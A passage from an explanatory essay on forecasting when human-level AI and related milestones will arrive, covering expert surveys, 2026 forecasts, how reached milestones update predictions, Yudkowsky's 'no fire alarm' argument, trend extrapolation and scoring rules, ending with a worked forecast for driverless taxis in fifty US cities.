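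Experts also seem to express more doubt when asked directly whether a milestone will be reached. Half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents who gave a year for a 90% chance chose 2075 or earlier. In 2026, after years of rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gave only an 80% chance by 2100, even though the milestone leaves out physical work. Experts probably haven't become that much more doubtful since 2013. More likely, people who have to give a date for a 90% chance tend to supply one, even if they would answer "80%" when asked for a probability.

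### Forecasts from late 2026

Several forecasts from the autumn of 2026 give far earlier dates than LEAP's. One is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published on 10 November. Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026) that another group, Sentinel, had also moved its date from 2031 to about 2028. Two founders of DeepMind also gave early dates, Demis Hassabis in The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) and Shane Legg in Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

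| Forecaster | Asked or published in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP's median expert | April–May | AGI in non-physical work, at up to five times human cost | About 20% by 2039 |
| Hassabis | October | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| AI Futures Project | November | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
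| Sentinel | November | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Legg | November | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |

Different definitions explain some of this. Legg has used "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is easier than beating nine professionals out of ten. LEAP's AGI also has to be on sale at a reasonable price, and most of the panel has to accept it, which could easily add a year or two. But the AI Futures Project's milestone is harder than LEAP's, and the project's forecasters still think it could well arrive more than ten years before the date by which LEAP's experts give AGI a 20% chance.

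Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If AI helps build better AI, which then does more of the research, progress could accelerate well beyond past trends. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

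METR had published an estimate of this kind for Anthropic five days earlier, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. This is more direct evidence than the surveyed researchers had in 2023. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The finding is also about well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best.

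LEAP's panellists answered six months before any of this came out. Some would presumably give earlier dates now, but their dates would have to move a long way to match the AI Futures Project's. The people forecasting early dates also aren't a random sample. Hassabis and Legg co-founded a company that is trying to build AGI, which gives them knowledge that most panellists lack and a reason to believe AGI is close.

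### Reasons for doubt, and disagreement without it

Few of the experts who answered "never" argued that human-level AI is impossible. Brown's *A.I. Experts* quotes one AAAI fellow from Etzioni's survey, who said that "we're competing with millions of years' evolution of the human brain". This is a reason to expect a long wait. Evolution also took millions of years to produce flight, but people built aeroplanes without repeating the process.

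In Müller and Bostrom's poll, about a third of respondents thought that still-unknown methods would be among the most important for reaching human-level AI. This too mostly supports wide uncertainty about the date, since an unknown method might be found next year or in a century. Another 18%, or about thirty people, chose "no method will ever contribute to this aim", which sounds like "never". But only seven respondents said that the chance of human-level AI would never reach 50%, so some of the thirty may have meant that no single method would be enough.

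In 2017, Walsh listed handling physical objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language as obstacles. Because these obstacles are specific, people can check the argument later. Language now looks like much less of an obstacle than it did then, but physical work is still a good reason to expect HLMI to take longer than LEAP's AGI, which doesn't include it.

Forecasters who expect human-level AI can still disagree by decades about when it will arrive. According to Grace and colleagues, the combined 2016 forecast of researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave it a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. A smaller gap remained in 2023. Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) points out that several of the 2016 respondents were almost certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

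Forecasts from formal models are no closer together. Grace and colleagues list one based on the computing power of brains, with a median of 2052, and another based on the number of insights researchers still need, with a median after the year 3000.

In 2016 Muehlhauser suggested why so many people give answers between these extremes. If they have no idea when a technology will arrive, ten years may feel like the soonest they can defend, and anything over fifty may feel overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. He noticed that the typical forecast had been moving later by about a year per year, as one would expect if people were choosing a comfortable number of years from now instead of a date. The 2023 survey broke that pattern, since the expected wait fell by much more than the time that had passed.

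Muehlhauser also tried to find out why particular people disagreed. Almost no one had written down enough of their reasoning for others to see which step they disagreed with. In conversation, he could sometimes change someone's mind about one part of the argument, such as how much weight to give past failures, but they rarely changed their forecast date. He suspected that the parts they had discussed had never had much influence on the date, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

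## What one reached milestone says about the date of the next

In the conversations described in Muehlhauser's *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015), some people changed their minds about part of the argument but kept their forecast date. People who do this may have a good reason. The chance that machines reach a milestone within ten years depends on the chance that they ever reach it and on how long that will take if they do. A forecaster can learn a lot from success on another milestone about whether machines will ever reach this one, without learning anything about how long it will take.

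The forecaster in the first example put *p* at 0.6 and the average wait at 30 years, which gives a 17% chance within ten years. The table shows how that forecast should change if a machine reaches a related milestone.

| What the success shows | *p* | Average wait | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 30 years | 17% | 58% |
| The next milestone is almost certainly reachable | 0.95 | 30 years | 27% | 92% |
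| Progress is three times as fast as expected | 0.60 | 10 years | 38% | 60% |
| Both | 0.95 | 10 years | 60% | 95% |

Speed matters more to the forecast for the next ten years. Removing all doubt about whether machines can reach the milestone multiplies that forecast by 1/*p*, which is only 1.67 here, while cutting the wait to a third more than doubles it. Over a century, the new information about speed adds only two percentage points, while settling whether machines can reach the milestone adds 34.

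This is true only for people who already thought success fairly likely. Someone who starts with *p* at 0.05 gives the milestone a 1.4% chance within ten years, and raising *p* to 0.95 increases that chance to 27%. AlphaGo's win therefore gave firm sceptics about machine intuition good reason to change their near-term forecasts. Programmers who had argued only about dates had less reason to change theirs, unless they also learned from the win that progress was faster than they had thought.

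Failure also changes *p*. If *t* years pass without success and the average wait is *m* years, the new value is

*p* × e^(−*t*/*m*) / (1 − *p* + *p* × e^(−*t*/*m*))

After ten years without success, the forecaster's *p* falls from 0.60 to 0.52, and the chance of success in the next ten years falls from 17% to 15%. The change is small because ten years of failure doesn't surprise someone who expects a thirty-year wait. If the forecaster had expected an average wait of ten years, *p* would have fallen to 0.36.

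### When a success is evidence about speed

Reaching a milestone is evidence of fast progress only if it happened sooner than expected. Suppose two milestones depend on the same kind of progress, and a forecaster thinks that progress is equally likely to be fast, with an average wait of 10 years for each milestone, or slow, with an average wait of 50 years. Each milestone then has a 41% chance of being reached within 10 years.

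If a machine reaches the first milestone after two years, fast progress becomes about four times as likely as slow progress, and the forecast chance of reaching the other milestone within ten years rises to 55%. If the first milestone takes forty years, slow progress becomes about five times as likely as fast progress, and the forecast falls to 26%. If it takes about twenty years, the forecast stays the same.

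Reaching a milestone can be a reason to expect the next one later, if the first came later than forecast. Passengers first rode in Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel about two years later than Sergey Brin had predicted, so anyone who had shared his forecast had no reason to expect other robots sooner. Pluribus won at poker in 2019, the year the median respondent had predicted in 2016, so its win should hardly have changed those researchers' other dates.

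### Why Go and driving differ

These calculations assume that the two milestones depend on the same progress and face similar obstacles. But the obstacles can be very different, as they are for Go and driving.

| | Go | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| What the test covers | The whole task, which is to win a match | A small sample of roads and situations |
| Failures that people accept | AlphaGo lost one game in five and still won | Human drivers are in one injury crash per 265,000 miles |
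| Cost of a trial | A little computing time | A real car near real people |
| Who kept working on it | DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017 | Several large companies, though GM gave up |
| From first success to ordinary use | Anyone could use a free superhuman program by 2022 | Waymo drives about one American mile in 16,000, 19 years after the Urban Challenge |

Much of the difference comes from how often the machine is allowed to fail. The six cars that finished DARPA's Urban Challenge in 2007 drove 360 miles in total. Even a perfect run over that distance would have ruled out only crash rates above about one per 120 miles. To get from that rate to the human rate for injury crashes, engineers would have to halve it eleven times. If we assume one halving a year, that would take until 2018. A car could therefore finish the course in 2007 and still need more than a decade of work to match human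 drivers.

Language models have a similar gap. In November 2026, METR's highest 50% time horizon for a public model was 27 hours. If METR's formula still holds at very high success rates, that model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 2 to 16 minutes, depending on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If horizons double every 3.6 months, models would need another two to three years to do 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability. So even after a model completes a day's work, a forecast of when customers can use it for such work depends on the failure rate they can accept.

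Engineers learn faster when trials are quick. They can have a modified Go program play thousands of games overnight, but they would need to drive a car with modified software about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than a human driver. Simulators help, but only with situations that someone has thought to simulate.

A success can also change how hard people try. Muehlhauser cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argued that once a technology works well enough to sell, even small improvements are worth large sums, which attracts more investment. Self-driving cars attracted such investment after the DARPA races, but in Go, beating the champion removed most of the reason to continue.

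By these features, mathematical proof resembles Go, because the proof is the whole goal, a computer can check it, and a failed attempt harms nobody. Surgery resembles driving. HLMI includes both kinds of work, so its date depends on whichever task machines take longest to master. If ten tasks had independent waits averaging ten years each, machines would take about 29 years on average to master them all, and about ten of those years would pass between the ninth task and the tenth.

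### Forecasts that stay about twenty years ahead

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950. They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of any range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern.

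One explanation for the pattern is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala called their result "weak evidence" that experts prefer that range. They found little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives because they hope it will save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

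The paper is better known for its conclusion that experts predict no differently from anyone else, which rests on a mistake. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the predictor was an expert. As a result, both the expert and non-expert groups included predictions by Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the figures for four groups.

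| Group | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups do look different. If the predicted waits had followed an exponential distribution with a median of 30 years, the median in a later version of the data, about 23% of predictions would still have been for 10 to 25 years ahead. The actual share among AI researchers who don't work on AGI is barely higher. Most of the clustering comes from AGI researchers and futurists, many of whom probably chose their work because they thought AI was fairly close.

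AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes that later version, which has 65 predictions after duplicates and other doubtful entries were removed. Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as many years away as later predictions did, which is what the joke implies. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of an overlapping collection came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The data are therefore weak evidence about whether experts in general keep moving their dates.

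People who volunteer a prediction in public also tend to give earlier dates than similar people in surveys. AI Impacts found a difference of roughly a decade, although only about half of the surveys it compared showed one. Old surveys weren't especially optimistic. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, also by AI Impacts, gives a median wait of fifty years in Michie's early poll of computer scientists, while later surveys commonly gave twenty to forty. Michie's poll offered no choice between twenty and fifty years, so its true median could have been lower.

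A forecast can be reasonable even if the predicted date never gets closer. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) gives the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still needed is twenty. Similarly, someone who expects a breakthrough at random, once in thirty years on average, should say "thirty years" every year until it happens. Repeating the forecast is suspicious only if the forecaster ignores evidence that the rate has changed.

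### Yudkowsky's argument that experts give no warning

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people should not wait for a clear sign that AGI is close before preparing for it. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave the building. He thinks no AI result will have the same effect for AGI, because people will always be able to argue about what the result means.

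Yudkowsky argues from history that inventions often look distant even to the people about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Most other people knew less than Wright and Fermi did, and Yudkowsky points out that an invention arrives when the best-informed team is ready, regardless of what everyone else knows.

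He also thinks researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with current tools, which improve quickly. In 2017 he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything the whole field of neural networks could do five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier wouldn't notice this progress in their own work, because they would always be working on something difficult.

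At a conference where a panel of prominent researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do in the next two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns on which the best programs then scored 50% to 60%. A few months later a program scored about 70%, which did not refute the prediction. But Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that most of the panel had no model of progress to support their confidence that AGI was far off.

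He has a further reason to doubt that people can learn much about the next milestone from one already reached. Nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence each task needs, so the first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thinks Deep Blue's win mainly showed that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo's methods were more general, so he took its win as stronger evidence about AI as a whole, though someone could still say that Go had just turned out to be easy.

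Parts of Yudkowsky's 2017 argument have held up well. Forecasters in late 2026 still disagree by more than a decade about when human-level AI will arrive, even with far more evidence than he had. But he also expected people to remain about as uncertain until very near its arrival. The researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, so a new system did change many minds, though it didn't settle the disagreement.

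### What trends could have shown

Yudkowsky's examples are about what people believed, and performance records may give better warning. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) examined 38 records of technological performance, such as bridge lengths and the power of explosives. The researchers extended each record's earlier trend and measured how many years ahead of it each new result was. A result a century ahead of the trend counted as a large jump.

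Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large jump that clearly broke with the earlier trend. AI Impacts had looked for technologies that might have jumped, so the figure for technology in general is probably lower. Each trend averaged about one such jump per thousand years, or a 1% chance in any decade, though some of the records cover very long periods with poor data. Chess ratings had no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet made the biggest advance in the field's main contest, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

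Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks more closely at the exceptions, some of which people could have predicted. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but those gains didn't affect the record until planes could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop, and then they all counted at once. Someone who had followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have forecast the jump.

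AI benchmarks can hide progress. A model that gets nine of a task's ten steps right scores zero if only the finished task counts. Once it can do the last step, its score may rise suddenly even though its abilities have grown steadily. Forecasters would need to measure the steps separately to predict the jump.

Nuclear weapons, by contrast, were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per weight, because they used a newly discovered source of energy. Tracking the power of ordinary explosives would not have helped Fermi, so this reply does not apply to Yudkowsky's best example.

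The reply's standard is also very loose for AI. AI Impacts doesn't count a jump of under ten years as a break from the trend, yet most of the famous disputes about AI dates concern errors of about that size. Coulom's forecast for Go was eight years too late, and the AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts disagree by little more than a decade. A technology can therefore stay on trend by AI Impacts' standard and still surprise almost everyone in the field.

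Grace (2021) makes a separate objection to the comparison with fire alarms. People often ignore real fire alarms, and they usually respond to dangers without an alarm, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first. In her view, people can choose when in that process to act. This seems to describe correctly how opinion changes, but it doesn't show that forecasters will get the date right.

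### How often experts are surprised

Wright's and Fermi's remarks are famous because the technologies arrived sooner than they expected. Few people remember an accurate forecast of fifty years. By contrast, all the self-driving forecasts on Brooks's list that had come due were too early, and Alexander repeats the energy experts' joke that fusion power is thirty years away and always will be.

Yudkowsky accepts that people also said flight was decades away when it really was. But he claims they would have said the same thing either way, so the forecast carried no information. Testing this requires knowing how often experts say "decades" when a breakthrough is near and how often they say it when it isn't. A collection of famous surprises shows only that the first rate is above zero. Suppose the rates are 60% and 90%, and 5% of technologies are near. Hearing "decades" should then lower the chance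 that a technology is near from 5% to 3.4%. The forecast would be some evidence, but far from a guarantee.

### Ways to put a date on the next milestone

A forecaster can estimate the date of the next milestone by asking experts, extending a trend, or looking at how long the same step took in an earlier field. Each method has worked in some cases and failed in others.

Armstrong and Sotala reviewed research on expert judgement and found that experts do best on repeated, predictable problems where they quickly learn whether they were right. Forecasting the date of human-level AI is nearly the opposite kind of problem, while forecasting next year's test scores comes much closer to meeting those conditions. This fits with forecasters doing well in AI Digest's one-year survey for 2025 and researchers ranking tasks poorly in 2022.

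Forecasting platforms provide feedback, but AI still seems harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. It compared the site's forecasts with a formula based only on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points across all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions, though the AI questions may just have been harder.

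Extending a trend is often at least as accurate as asking people. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review by Mullins of past technology forecasts, in which quantitative trends were usually more accurate than expert judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* similarly reports that the typical forecaster in the 2022 tournament didn't beat a simple trend line.

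The choice of scale matters when extrapolating a percentage. The record score on the MATH benchmark rose from 50.3% in June 2022 to 69.6% in June 2023. A straight line through those scores gives an impossible score of over 100% by January 2025. Extending the trend in the odds of a correct answer instead gives 89% for that month, when the actual record was 94.8%. The odds method would have predicted that score about a year too late. This example was chosen with the answer known, but it fairly illustrates what a simple method can do.

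*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. It recommends comparing several trends, such as computing power, benchmark scores and task length, and being more confident when they agree. But agreement among these three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent trends, because more computing power raises both the scores and the task lengths. If spending on computers slowed, all three extrapolations could be wrong at the same time.

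A forecaster can get a date from a trend only if they know what level the milestone requires. Levy knew the world chess champion's rating, so he could see when the trend would reach it. People have tried to date human-level AI by projecting when computing power will match the human brain's, but Muehlhauser gives this little weight because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had spoken to thought software would be the main obstacle.

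Armstrong and Sotala distinguish milestones that need mostly hard work and money from those that need a new idea. They think people can predict hard work fairly well but can rarely say when an idea will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2012 they thought its age suggested that a proof probably wasn't close. As a rough rule, a problem that has been open for *a* years has an *x*/(*a* + *x*) chance of being solved in the next *x* years. For the Riemann hypothesis in 2012, this gives about an 8% chance within fourteen years. Alpöge released the proof in the fourteenth year. Low odds were reasonable in 2012, but no rule based on the problem's age could have allowed for the arrival of AI that does mathematics.

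Past delays are the least reliable guide. Chess programs took eight years to go from beating grandmasters to beating the champion. A forecaster who applied that delay to Go in October 2015 would have predicted a date more than seven years too late. Driverless cars took about twelve years to go from the Urban Challenge to public rides. The delays were shorter where trials were cheap and funding grew, so it makes sense to use a past delay only from a field with similar trial costs and funding growth.

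### Scoring a date before the event

Most forecasts of human-level AI aren't due yet, but forecasters who give probabilities for several years can be graded as each year passes. Someone who gave a milestone a 10% chance of being reached by 2024, 30% by 2026 and 50% by 2030 will have two Brier scores by the end of 2026. If the milestone hasn't been reached by then, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09.

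Scoring forecasts on one deadline at a time can give a nearly correct forecast a worse score than one that is decades off. Suppose an early forecaster gives a 90% chance that a machine will reach a milestone in mid-2025 and a 10% chance of mid-2026. A late forecaster gives 10% for mid-2025 and 90% for mid-2060. The machine reaches the milestone on 7 January 2026. On the question of whether it would do so by the end of 2025, the early forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.81 and the late one gets 0.01, where lower is better.

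A score for the whole curve avoids this. Let *P(t)* be the forecast probability of success by date *t*, and let *A(t)* be 0 before the success and 1 afterwards. The score, called the continuous ranked probability score, is

∫ (*P(t)* − *A(t)*)² d*t*

When a forecaster names one date with certainty, this score equals the error in years. In the example, it is about 0.4 years for the early forecaster and 28 years for the late one, which matches most people's sense of who was closer. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the scorer has to choose a distant end date, or the score will grow without limit.

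The method can also give a running score before the event, but that score favours people who expect a long wait. On 1 January 2026 the late forecaster in the example would still have been ahead, because only the early one had put much probability on a date that had passed. Years without success also do little to distinguish someone who doubts that success will come from someone who expects it to take a long time. The forecaster with *p* at 0.6 and the colleague who was certain but expected to wait 54 years both gave an 83% chance to ten years without success, so that outcome would not favour either. Even after fifty years, the evidence would favour the doubter by only 1.3 to 1.

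Asking the same people about nearer milestones is more practical. Yudkowsky's question to the panel works well for this, because anyone who is confident about what AI won't do in ten years should be able to name easier things it won't do in two, and everyone can soon check the answers. Bad two-year forecasts are a reason to distrust a ten-year forecast, though good ones don't guarantee that it will be right.

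### An open milestone: driverless taxis in fifty cities

Brooks predicted that driverless taxis won't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, which is still almost thirteen months away. A clear criterion for reaching that threshold would be that, on a single day, the public can pay for a ride with no employee in the car within the limits of at least 50 of those cities. The criterion should also specify whether paused services count.

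Driverless taxis already work in several cities, so few people doubt that they are possible. People are still unsure about snow, permits and cost, and each new city has streets and weather that the cars haven't driven in. The forecast is about deployment, so forecasters would learn almost nothing about the date from one more impressive ride.

The projected date depends on how one extends the trend. Brooks counted five cities with Waymo in January 2026, and by November the company was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, Waymo would reach 50 in about November 2027, just before the deadline. If it kept adding the same number each month, it would reach 50 at the end of 2029. Both dates are rough because the first count was of cities and the second was of metropolitan areas.

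Growth may be slower than a constant percentage rate, because growth in Waymo's rides has already slowed and a bad accident could lead other states to follow California in restricting its cars. But competitors might open in cities that Waymo hasn't reached. The table gives a forecast based on these possibilities. Its weights are rough judgements that readers can replace.

| What happens | Weight | Chance of fifty cities by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2030 |
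|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth continues | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| About one new city a month | 50% | 5% | 70% |
| Growth stalls | 30% | 0% | 20% |
| Overall | | About 15% | 60% |

Certainty that taxis will eventually reach fifty cities would hardly change the probability for 2027, because a stalled company could still recover long after the deadline. Moving 20 points of weight from steady growth to percentage growth would raise that probability to about 26%. News about how quickly Waymo is adding cities is therefore more useful for this forecast than another argument about whether the technology works.

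If the fiftieth city opens in February 2028, the forecaster who gave 15% for the end of 2027 will get a good Brier score of about 0.02. Someone who gave 80% for the same deadline will score 0.64, even though the opening missed it by only two months. Their forecasts for later years would show which of them had the better idea of the date.
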